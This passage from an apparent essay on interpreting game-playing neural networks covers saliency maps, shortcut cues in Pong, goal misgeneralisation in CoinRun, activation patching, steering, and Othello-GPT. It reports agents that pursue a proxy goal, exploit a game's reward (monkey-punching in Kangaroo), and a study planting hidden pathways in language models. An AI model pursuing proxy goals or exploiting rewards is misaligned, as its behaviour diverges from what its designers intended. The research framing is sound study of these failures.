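A network's own patterns can also show up in how its output changes when parts of the input disappear. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, studied the value network of KataGo, a Go program that learned from self-play. They looked for groups of stones whose combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. For two stones, the basic measure is

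I = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

Here v is the network's estimate of the log odds that White will win. Suppose v is 0.1 with neither stone on the board, 0.4 with only the first, 0.3 with only the second, and 1.5 with both. Then I = 1.5 − 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9, so the two stones together raise v by 0.9 more than the sum of their separate effects.

Zhou and colleagues selected ten stones on each board and ran the network on all 1,024 boards made by keeping or removing each stone. After some refinements to the method, more than 90% of the possible groups of these stones had only small effects. Accounting for the network's estimate on a single board still took 100 to 250 groups, so they looked for smaller combinations that kept recurring. They marked 50 of these by hand, with guidance from professional players.

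Some of the results made sense to the professionals. In one game, adding a white stone to a shape lowered its value, and they agreed that the stone was a wasted move. Other results confused them. One combination of four stones favoured White with a score of 1.34, but replacing one of the four with another stone changed the score to −1.71, in Black's favour.

The confusing cases could reflect knowledge that Go players lack, or they could be products of the method. Removing stones creates boards with far more stones of one colour than the other, and such boards were rare in the network's training. Zhou and colleagues found that the network's estimates were distorted on these boards and added a correction, but it may not remove every effect. Because they worked from the network's output, the shapes they found are patterns in its evaluations and do not identify an internal state that could be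 true or false.

### Does the game or the researcher supply the concepts?

When a network's features look like forks or piece safety, one explanation is that the rules of the game make these things useful to any strong player, human or not. Another is that researchers recognise human concepts because those are the only ones they have. Most of these studies reduce the role of human labels without removing it:

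| Study | What the network learned from | Where human judgement came in |
|---|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues (factorisation) | Self-play | Interpreting the patterns |
| Poupart | Self-play | Choosing and naming the features to present |
| Schut and colleagues | Self-play | Describing the concepts through human ones |
| Zhou and colleagues | Self-play | Selecting 50 combinations of stones |
| Tan and colleagues | Scripted moves, then reward | Choosing the eight concepts to score |
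| Monroe and colleagues | Human games | Choosing the layers and naming the features |

Monroe and colleagues chose their two layers partly because these seemed in early checks to have the most interpretable features. That was a sensible use of limited computing power, but it makes the sample weak evidence of how common such features are in the rest of the network.

For simple concepts, I find the explanation from the game more convincing. AlphaZero never saw a human game, yet many human concepts became much easier to decode from its network as it trained. The researchers' choice of concepts can't explain that rise, because they used the same list throughout. McGrath and colleagues also trained AlphaZero a second time and got very similar results, but they used the same list for both runs. Both networks could therefore have been representing the same closely related concepts that weren't on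 the list, as in the example of the queen at risk.

A better test would compare networks before anybody names their features. Researchers could train autoencoders on several self-play networks with different architectures and starting weights, then match features that are active on the same positions. If the features that recur across networks are mostly ones that people can name, learning the game probably leads networks towards human concepts. If nameless features recur just as often, learning the game leads networks towards certain concepts, but people have words for only some of them.

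A blind naming test would measure how much of a feature's apparent meaning comes from the researchers. Annotators would describe each feature from some of the positions that activate it, then predict which new positions will activate it. The new positions would include near misses, such as a queen that is attacked but safe. Some features would come from an untrained network, and the annotators wouldn't know which. If they found convincing names for those too, and predicted the trained network's features no better, the names would reflect the annotators' ideas more than anything the network had learned.

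Changing the rules of the game would provide another test. In a version of chess where each side makes two moves per turn, a fork would lose much of its force, because the defender could move both attacked pieces to safety. If features for forks appeared in networks trained on ordinary chess but not in networks trained on this version, that would be good evidence that the features come from the game.

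## Changing the game to see what an agent tracks

Changing the rules of a game can show where an agent's features come from, and smaller changes can show which feature of the screen the agent follows. If two features always occur together in training, an agent earns the same reward whichever one it relies on, and its play in the ordinary game looks the same either way. To tell which one it relies on, a researcher can alter the game so that the features no longer occur together, leave the network unchanged, and see which one the agent's behaviour follows. The gust of wind in the three-column game did this by separating where the ball is from where it will land.

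Such tests can expose a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training only because it is correlated with what matters. Researchers have also looked for shortcuts without changing the game by mapping which parts of the screen affect an agent's output. In Pong, these maps did not show a shortcut that two small changes to the game revealed.

### What a saliency map measures

A saliency map highlights the regions of the screen to which a network's output is most sensitive. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred one small patch of the current frame at a time and measured the change in the policy output:

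S = ½‖u − u′‖²

Here u is the list of scores the network gives the actions before converting them to probabilities, and u′ is the list after the blur. Suppose the scores for "up" and "down" are (2.0, 0.5). If blurring the ball changes them to (1.6, 0.7), the ball's patch gets a saliency of ½(0.4² + 0.2²) = 0.10. If blurring the opponent's paddle changes them to (0.8, 1.3), that patch gets ½(1.2² + 0.8²) = 1.04, about ten times as much.

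Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. As the ball approached, the maps highlighted little except the agent's own paddle. They did not highlight the ball until after the kill shot. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of actions that exploited the game's predictability and had overfitted to this opponent.

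The ball's low saliency is weak evidence that the agent ignored it. The method blurs only the current frame, and this agent had a memory that carried over information from earlier frames, which could have included the ball's course.

The maps did expose a shortcut that the researchers had planted. The researchers added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that showed which action an expert agent had chosen, and trained new agents to predict that action. Control agents saw random hints. The two kinds of agent played alike, but their maps differed clearly in all three games tested. When 31 students watched videos of two Breakout agents, 48% picked the one that relied on hints as having the more robust strategy. After they also saw the maps, 26% did. This was an easy case, because the hints occupied a separate part of the screen that a player would otherwise have no reason to look at.

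Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested the popular interpretation that saliency maps in Breakout show an agent has learned to aim at tunnels. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it, and the maps highlight the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues used a reimplementation of the game that let them edit its state, and reflected the wall to move the tunnel to the other side. The high saliency did not reappear around the moved tunnel, even when they also reflected the ball and paddle. This undermines the map as evidence of aiming, though it does not show that the agent never aims.

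They also surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps, only three of which came with further experimental evidence. One claim was that an agent had noticed a diver but misrepresented it as an enemy and shot at it. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what observation could refute this. A map can show that the diver affects the network's output, but not whether the network represents it as an enemy. Some maps may not reflect what a network has learned at all. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal note in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) that earlier research had found that common methods produce believable maps even for networks with random weights.

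### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found the Pong shortcut while building agents whose choices people can follow. These agents receive a list of the objects on the screen, compute relations between them such as distances, and choose an action with a decision tree. In one position, the tree's choice depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and little on the ball.

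This happens because the game's program makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues let a random player run for 100,000 frames, recorded the two heights every ten frames, and found a correlation of 0.996. An agent that keeps its paddle level with the opponent's will therefore usually be level with the ball. The ball also flickers, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable cue.

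They tested the idea with two altered versions of Pong. In one, the opponent is invisible but plays as usual. In the other, the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball, so its movement no longer shows where the ball is going. In ordinary Pong, their pixel-based PPO agent averaged 16.4 points, against −20.7 for random play. With the opponent invisible, both this agent and the decision-tree agent dropped to about the level of random play. Several DQN agents' scores dropped similarly.

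The saliency maps had not revealed this problem. For PPO and DQN agents, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of an agent that watches the ball and aims away from the opponent. But a saliency map shows that a region matters, not what information the network takes from it. Suppose an agent uses the opponent's paddle to decide how high to go and the ball only to decide when to move. Blurring either would change its output, so the map would highlight both. Blurring also obscures an object without moving it, so it can't show which object the agent follows when the two cues conflict.

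A screen without an opponent is unlike anything the agent saw in training, so the network might fail on it for reasons unrelated to the ball's height. Freezing the opponent avoids this problem, because every object is still on the screen and only the correlation is gone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports that in this version a DQN agent's score fell from 19 to −15 and a PPO agent's from 18 to −15. Three relatives of DQN also lost heavily. Yet an opponent that stands still half the time should be no harder to beat.

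The exception was an agent trained with IMPALA, an algorithm that learns from many copies of the game running in parallel. Its score fell only from 9 to 6, a difference within the margin of error, so the shortcut is common among Pong agents but not inevitable. Delfosse and colleagues also removed the opponent from the list of objects that their decision-tree agents receive. The resulting agents scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for agents given the opponent, and could also play when the opponent was invisible.

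Scores show that most of these agents depend on the opponent's paddle, but not exactly how they use it. A more direct test would be to put the opponent's paddle at one height and the ball at another, and record which one the agent's paddle moves towards. Even a clear result would not settle whether the state that guides the agent is about the opponent's paddle or the ball, because theories of content differ on this.

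### Atari games made easier

Blüml and colleagues extended the approach to many other games. Their software, HackAtari, overwrites bytes in the console's memory while a game runs, and offers more than 224 variations of 33 games. They tested six pixel-based algorithms on 17 of the games, without further training. The table gives some scores for three of the algorithms, with the ordinary game first and the altered game second.

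| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent freezes after its return | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Boxing: the player's figure is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball are red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout: all bricks are red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
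| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

To compare games, they measured what share of its lead over a random player each agent lost when the game changed. If a random player scores −20.7 in both versions of Pong, the DQN agent's lead shrinks from 39.7 points to 5.7, a loss of 86%. Even IMPALA, which generally coped best, lost more than half its lead in 10 of the 15 games used to compare agents with people.

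Blüml and colleagues warn that a drop in score does not by itself show that an agent relied on a shortcut, because the agent may just be bad at adapting. Earlier studies had tested agents on harder versions of games, where people do worse too. Blüml and colleagues therefore concentrated on changes that should make a game easier, and checked this with volunteers (the paper gives their number as both 128 and 134). Each volunteer practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the altered version for 15. Average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, fell slightly in Bank Heist, and fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed.

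People had an advantage in this comparison because they always played the altered version last and could keep learning during it, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. Part of the human improvement may therefore be due to practice. But this advantage cannot explain why a Freeway agent goes from 27 successful crossings to none when the traffic stops.

A change that is easy for people can be strange to a network, so a drop in performance is limited evidence about what the network tracks. When a red paddle ruins an agent's play in Breakout, we learn that its network depends on brightness or colour, but it may still have tracked the paddle's position before the change. The Freeway agent might have learned to wait for a gap between cars, and a gap may never come when the cars stand still. The evidence for a shortcut is stronger in Pong, because Delfosse and colleagues identified the cue, measured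 its correlation with the ball, and found a decision tree that used it.

In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points than the rescue, as Delfosse and colleagues point out. An agent that has learned to punch monkeys will score nothing in a version of the game without them, even if it registers everything on the screen correctly.

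Researchers can also use the agent's own outputs to choose which situations to examine. Rupprecht and colleagues trained a network to generate realistic game screens, then searched for screens on which a DQN agent gave a high value to a particular action. In Seaquest, where a submarine must surface for air, many of the screens found for every action showed the oxygen almost gone, although going up was the only sensible action in that situation. When they watched the agent play, it mostly died of suffocation. The agent may have failed to detect the oxygen gauge, or it may have detected the gauge but not used it when valuing actions.

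### The coin that moved

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents earned reward only by reaching the coin. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

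An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often, because the coin may lie in its path. Langosco and colleagues therefore estimated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a similar baseline. The agent's skill at staying alive could explain this small difference.

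Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. That is not the only way to describe it. The agent may want the coin and be wrong about where it is, or it may want to reach the end of the level and be right about where that is:

| Interpretation | What the agent wants | Content of the state that guides it | After the coin moves |
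|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken belief | To reach the coin | The coin is at the right-hand end | False |
| Different goal | To reach the right-hand end | The end of the level is to the right | True |

Both explanations predict that the agent will run past the coin. As in Papineau's equation with two unknowns, we cannot use success semantics to tell whether the guiding state is false until we know what the agent wants. Langosco and colleagues use the language of belief when they suggest that such an agent "might not recognize the coin" in a new place.

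Their formal definition does not settle the matter. It treats behaviour as evidence about which reward R an agent is pursuing:

probability of R given the path ∝ (probability of the path given R) × (prior probability of R)

One common formula makes the probability of a path proportional to e raised to the reward collected along it. Suppose the rewards "reach the coin" and "reach the end" are equally likely beforehand and equally easy to satisfy. A run that misses the coin and reaches the end collects 0 under the first reward and 1 under the second, so the second becomes e¹/e⁰ ≈ 2.7 times as probable as the first. But an agent that wanted the coin and wrongly believed it was at the end would take the same path and produce the same ratio. The formula has no term for beliefs, so it treats every such mistake as a difference in goals.

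More varied training fixes the behaviour but doesn't show which interpretation is right, because the variety could have taught the agents either to want the coin or to recognise it in new places. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents went for the moved coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another replication, found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere.

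When the standard agent in *CoinRun* reaches the end of the level and finds only a wall, it stays stuck there. A second agent, which kept learning from the altered levels without receiving any reward in them, went back for the coin. The standard agent's failure to search elsewhere is not good evidence that it didn't want the coin, because Langosco and colleagues' agents had no memory from one step to the next. It could not keep track of having already looked at the end of the level.

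Knowing whether the policy network detects the moved coin would help explain why the agent runs past it. If the network does detect the coin, a different goal would be the better explanation. The agent may also have no single goal. Langosco and colleagues concluded that the policy had learned to move right, while the value estimate depended on a location in the level.

The same ambiguity affects Pong. An agent that follows a frozen opponent seems to misjudge the ball's height only if we assume that it wants to return the ball. If it wants only to keep its paddle level with the opponent's, it succeeds. The training reward favours the view that it wants to return the ball, because the agent earned points by getting the ball past its opponent. But the same reasoning implies that the CoinRun agent wants the coin, since it was rewarded for reaching it.

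### Value estimates in Crafter

Changing the input to a value network might reveal more directly which outcomes an agent has learned to predict. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, tried this with a PPO agent in Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and eventually mines a diamond. The player earns 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and it gains or loses 0.1 points for each unit of health gained or lost. The agent receives a list of symbols instead of pixels, so it is easy to change one item without changing the rest.

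Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues took 3,483 moments just before the agent mined its first diamond and made four versions of each, with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe. If the value network has learned the rule, it should give the highest estimate to the version with both. It did so in 95.6% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. Similar tests succeeded in 87.7% of cases for iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, and in 99.3% for plants, which the player can eat only when ripe. The plant test compared two versions, so chance was 50%.

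The ordering is weaker evidence of the rule than these percentages suggest. A network that added 0.5 for a diamond and 0.1 for a pickaxe would give the four versions 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 and 0. It would always produce the expected order without having learned that the diamond requires the pickaxe. Another test by Naderi and colleagues partly answers this objection. They swapped the inventories of early and late moments in the same game, and the fuller late inventory lowered the estimate at both moments in 89.1% of games. If a pickaxe usually lowers the estimate too, a network that adds separate values would rate the diamond higher without the pickaxe than with it. A more direct test would measure how much the pair adds beyond the items' separate effects, as Zhou and colleagues did for pairs of Go stones.

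The inventory result shows that the value network uses its own shortcut. The game rewards each achievement only once, so a full inventory is a sign that little reward remains. The agent has no memory of what it has done, so it uses its inventory as a substitute.

The tests for water and food are closer to the rules of the game. Seeing water should raise the estimate most when the agent is both thirsty and in poor health. It did in 82.3% of cases, and the figure for food was 83.2%. Naderi and colleagues call what the network learned an implicit world model, although nobody trained it to predict the next state. The evidence comes from one trained agent and concerns expected reward, which is only part of what a world model would contain.

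It is also evidence about the value network, not about what drives the agent. In PPO, the value estimate guides training but doesn't choose the actions, and in CoinRun the agent's actions didn't match the value estimate.

Still, the estimates can help explain behaviour that looks like a failure to notice danger. In 69% of 10,000 test games, the agent died by walking into lava. Dying in lava doesn't reduce its reward, while starving reduces it by 0.1 for each unit of health lost. Just before entering the lava, the agent was almost always short of food, water or energy. In 72% of cases its value estimate was also negative, meaning that, by its own estimate, ending the game immediately was better than continuing.

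Naderi and colleagues then trained a second agent with a 2-point penalty for dying. It stopped ending its games in lava, and it mined diamonds and ate plants more often. An agent can therefore learn to avoid lava from the same input. But the second agent was a different network trained on a different reward, so its behavior can't show whether the first agent's policy had also registered the lava.

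## Changing internal states to see what an agent uses

The Crafter agent that kept walking into lava may have had an internal state that registered the lava, but changing the game or the reward can't show whether such a state influenced its moves. A researcher can test this by keeping the game the same and changing the network's activations while it computes a move. Harding's criterion of Use calls for this kind of intervention.

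### Adding a multiple of a probe's direction

One common intervention, called steering, treats the weights of a linear probe as a direction in which to push the activations:

h′ = h + αw

The researcher runs the network up to the layer that the probe reads, adds α times each weight to the matching activation, and lets the remaining layers compute the output from h′. The number α sets the size and sign of the push. Its effect on the probe's own output is easy to calculate:

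w·h′ + b = (w·h + b) + α‖w‖²

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The opening section's probe for attacks on the queen had w = (0.8, −1.0, 0.4), so ‖w‖² = 0.64 + 1.00 + 0.16 = 1.8. For the activations (2.0, 0.5, 1.0), the probe's sum was 1.0, which means the queen is probably attacked. Lowering the sum to −1.0 requires α = −2/1.8, or about −1.11. The new activations are roughly (1.11, 1.61, 0.56), and the probe now classifies the queen as probably safe.

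The formula guarantees this change, so only the move the network then chooses is evidence about the network. A direction can work well for reading a fact but poorly for changing it, as the edits to Atari world models showed.

### Copying activations from another position

Activation patching takes its new values from a real run of the network instead of calculating them from a probe. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure for language models. In a chess network it would go like this:

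1. Choose two positions that differ in one respect, such as whether a bishop attacks the queen.
2. Run the network on the first position and save its activations.
3. Run it on the second position, but overwrite some of the activations with the saved ones.
4. Compare the output with the network's normal outputs for the two positions.

Repeating this for different channels or layers shows which of them carry the difference between the positions to the output.

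The effect of copying activations between runs depends on the direction. Suppose either of two components can make the network retreat the queen. Copying one component's activations from the "attacked" run into the "safe" run triggers the retreat, so that component is sufficient. Copying its activations from "safe" into "attacked" doesn't prevent the retreat, because the other component still triggers it. If the network needs both components to respond, copying one component's "attacked" activations into the "safe" run doesn't trigger the retreat, but copying its "safe" activations into the "attacked" run prevents it.

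A patch that has no effect is weak evidence that the network doesn't use the patched component. Heimersheim and Nanda note that some language models have backup components, which take over when a researcher disrupts the usual ones. In one study, the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

### A decodable fact that changes nothing

In an invented network, one layer has two units, h₁ and h₂. The next layer gives "retreat the queen" a score of h₁ + h₂ and always gives "push a pawn" a score of 2.5. The network plays the move with the higher score. Only four pairs of activations ever occur:

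| Queen | Moves played so far | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | Retreat score, h₁ + h₂ | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | Even number | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Retreat |
| Attacked | Odd number | 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 | Retreat |
| Safe | Even number | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Push |
| Safe | Odd number | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | Push |

A linear probe with weights (1, −1) classifies the number of moves as even or odd without error, because h₁ − h₂ is positive exactly when the number is even. Steering the first row along this direction with α = −1 turns (2, 1) into (1, 2). The probe's output changes from "even" to "odd", but the retreat score is still 3 and the network still retreats the queen. Steering along this direction can't change the move for any value of α, because it subtracts from one unit the same amount it adds to the other.

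A probe with weights (1, 1) and b = −2 is just as accurate about whether the queen is attacked. Steering the first row along this probe's direction with α = −1 gives (1, 0), so the retreat score drops to 1 and the network pushes a pawn. Probes can decode both facts perfectly from the same two units, but only the attack affects the move.

Switching off whole units would have hidden this difference. Setting h₁ to zero changes the first row to (0, 1), and the network pushes a pawn. A researcher who knew only that h₁ helps to encode the number of moves might conclude that the network uses that number.

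### Ladders in Leela Zero

Leela Zero is an open-source Go program that learned from self-play almost exactly as AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, did. Its strongest network has 40 layers of 256 channels, and its input contains only the stones and the side to move. Many Go programs use separate code to help with ladders, but Leela Zero has to work them out without it. In a ladder, the attacker chases the defender's stones and usually succeeds unless the defender already has a stone, called a ladder breaker, in the path of the chase.

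Researchers generated 50 pairs of boards. The two boards in each pair had the same ladder, but only one had a breaker. The researchers switched off the tree search and measured the probability that the policy gave to the attacker's next ladder move. The geometric mean of this probability was 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one, so the network takes breakers into account.

They then copied activations from the board with the breaker into a run on the board without it. They scored each patch by how much of the gap it closed:

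effect = (patched − no breaker) / (breaker − no breaker)

All three quantities are log probabilities of the ladder move. An effect of 0% means that the patch did not change this log probability, and 100% means that the patch changed it to the value it has when the breaker is on the board.

Patching channel 118 alone in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9%. Applied to the averages, that would cut the probability of the ladder move from about 40% to under 6%. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%. The patch overwrites 1,805 numbers, a small fraction of the network's activations. Information can travel only two points across the board per layer, and in the researchers' example channel 118 responded to the breaker about as early as that limit allows.

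The researchers identified 154 combinations of layer and channel that help produce this signal in channel 118, but together these accounted for only about 40% of the channel's effect. The results come from artificial boards with ladders running in one direction. The other directions seem to have similar channels of their own.

### Redirecting an agent in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze, which it sees as an image. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right. Mini and colleagues looked at 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a 16-by-16 grid, and picked out 11 whose activations seemed to track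 the cheese's position.

They first replaced these channels' activations with ones from other mazes and checked the agent's most probable action at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. That action changed in 40% of 200 test mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. This suggests that the channels influence the agent mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

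A finer measure gives a less clear picture. Across all the squares of 30 mazes, the swaps changed the action probabilities by these average amounts:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 that follow the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese makes a difference only for the channels that track it. But replacing those channels still has 70% as much effect when the cheese hasn't moved, so they must carry other information too. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the results are weaker than they would expect if the channels depended only on the cheese.

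They also edited a channel by hand, setting one activation out of 32,768 to +5.5. This often sent the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze, even past the real cheese. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the steps leading directly to it. In 13-by-13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 for the single edit and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

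These figures describe single steps, so they overstate how reliably the edit works. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the agent would complete a ten-step route without a wrong turn only about 1.3% of the time, although it could still arrive after a detour. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to target. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any edit, so the network must also respond to cheese in other ways.

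In another test, Mini and colleagues took the network's activations for a maze with cheese and subtracted its activations for the same maze without cheese. Removing this difference from the network's activations while the agent played made it much less likely to go for the cheese, and often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding the difference had no effect.

### Othello-GPT, which nobody trained to win

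The best-known edits to a decoded game board were made in Othello-GPT, a small transformer that was never rewarded for a game's outcome. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it to continue lists of moves from the board game Othello. The main version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. It receives only the names of squares, so it would have to compute which discs are on the board from the moves.

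Li and colleagues could decode the board from the network's activations using a small neural network as the probe, but not using a linear probe. They then edited the activations until the probe's output changed to a different colour for one disc, and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had 0.12 errors on average, counting both missed legal moves and illegal ones, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits also worked for boards that legal play can never reach.

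*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes work after all if the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Adding a probe's direction to the activations reduced the errors to 0.10. Late in the game, however, the network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board, so it seems to have other ways of finding legal moves than using the board that the probe decodes.

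These effects are larger and cleaner than those in the maze, but Othello-GPT predicts the next move in a game record, so a terrible move counts as correct if it was the one played. Under success semantics, its states could still have truth conditions if success meant predicting legal moves. That would not show whether an agent that learned to win has similar states.

### Activations that no position produces

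Every intervention puts a network into a state that its input did not cause, and perhaps one that no input could cause. In the invented chess network, suppose a researcher copies only h₁ from the second row into the first. The result is (1, 1), a combination that the next layer never normally receives. The retreat score falls to 2 and the network pushes a pawn, although the queen is attacked in both positions. The abnormal combination caused this change, which a researcher could mistake for evidence that the number of moves matters.

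Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that patching single units will eventually produce unnatural activations in most cases. They also found such activations with three popular kinds of intervention on language models. Many of these activations are harmless. For example, adding (5, −5) to the invented network's units would take them far outside their normal range without changing the retreat score. An unnatural state is a problem if it activates a part of the network that is inactive in ordinary use and that part happens to produce the expected output.

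In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested this danger by planting hidden pathways in language models. The pathways were inactive on every test sentence, so they did not affect the models' normal answers. But when Liu and Chen trained an algorithm to find directions that change the answer, it often found ones that worked through the planted pathways. For sentences about gender, these pathways accounted for most of the decision in 81 to 100% of the algorithm's successes, except for one type of pathway designed to be hard to detect. The interventions that worked through planted pathways were not unusually far from natural activations.

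It is less clear how often this happens in unmodified networks. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units behaving abnormally. In a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one task and a deliberately restricted search. Liu and Chen's test also can't reliably detect pathways in which each unit stays within its normal range but the combination is unusual.

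For game-playing agents, the risk depends on the intervention. The Leela Zero patches used activations from a nearly identical board, so their effects are hard to dismiss as artefacts. The risk is higher for the maze edit, because Mini and colleagues chose +5.5 by trying different values on one maze. The swaps between mazes reduce this risk somewhat, because they gave each channel values that a real maze had produced.

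### What an effect on behaviour leaves open

Even a natural-looking edit may affect the network's moves by changing its representation of a different fact from the one the researcher intended. In the example of the queen that is *attacked* or *at risk*, a probe for "attacked" could put weight on units that track risk. If the network's moves depend only on risk, steering along the probe's direction will still make it retreat the queen, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that it uses "attacked" to choose its moves.

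Patching can separate being attacked from being at risk if the queen is attacked in both positions but at risk in only one. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a positive result identifies activations that deal with the *difference* between the two inputs, so its interpretation depends on what else differs between them.

Leela Zero's channel 118 is better described as tracking "a defending stone lies along this path" than "this ladder will fail". The pairs of boards used to study it differed in whether the ladder would work, so they could not distinguish these descriptions. When the researchers moved one of the attacker's stones so that there was no longer a ladder, the channel's activations hardly changed, while the policy's output changed completely. The first description could be true of a board with no ladder, where "this ladder will fail" would have nothing to refer to.

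Better controls can rule out some candidates for what an internal state represents, but may leave more than one. For example, warming a thermostat's sensor by hand switches the heating off whether the thermostat's state represents the room's temperature or the sensor's.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss what else a feature needs to represent something. One proposal is that the feature must cause the relevant behaviour and be used in a way that explains why the system succeeds. Another adds that training can give a state the *function* of representing one thing, so that activating it for something else counts as an error. Testing either proposal takes more than an intervention, because the first depends on what counts as success and the second on the network's history.

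Whether the edited maze agent's internal state can be false depends on what the 11 channels represent. Mini and colleagues describe them as representing a goal. If so, setting an activation to +5.5 gives the agent a new destination, which is neither true nor false. But if the channels represent where the cheese is, the edit makes the agent represent cheese where there is none, and that state is false. Subtracting the cheese's contribution often resembles hiding the cheese. This fits the location interpretation, but it also fits the goal interpretation, because an agent that sees no cheese has no reason to make it a destination. The intervention shows that the channels help to steer the agent, but not whether they act as something like a belief or something like a desire.

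## Future moves in chess networks

Unlike the cheese in a maze or the stone that breaks a ladder, a move that a player will make two turns later is not yet on the screen or board. The current position determines the best line of play, as it determines every other concept, but working out that line normally takes a search through moves and replies.

With tree search switched off, a chess network produces a move in one pass through its layers. It might find a sacrifice by computing that the opponent will capture the piece and that a rook will then give checkmate. Or it might recognise that the position resembles others in which such a sacrifice worked, without computing what follows.

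In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for the first process, which they call look-ahead, in Leela Chess Zero. Their version of Leela is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, trained to match the choices that an earlier version made with search. A slightly smaller Leela network, playing without search, has earned ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which is below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

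A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a separate vector of activations for each. Leela treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so every layer has a separate vector for each square, such as h4 or g6. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which pass information between squares. A head computes a 64-by-64 table of weights that set how much each square's vector receives from every other square. After the last layer, the network scores a move using only the vectors of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on, called the target square. Jenner's team therefore thought that earlier layers might store information about *future* moves on the squares of those moves.

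### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

The team started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a recorded best line for both sides. They count each side's turn as a move, so the third move is the player's second. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate.

The researchers used a much smaller network, with 390,000 parameters, to filter out puzzles that simple patterns might solve. They discarded a puzzle if this network gave any of the player's moves in the solution a probability above 10%. They also kept only puzzles where Leela gave each of those moves at least 50% and the small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was nearly forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

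These are unusual positions. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. In the original collection the figure was 47%.

### What the network stores on the third move's square

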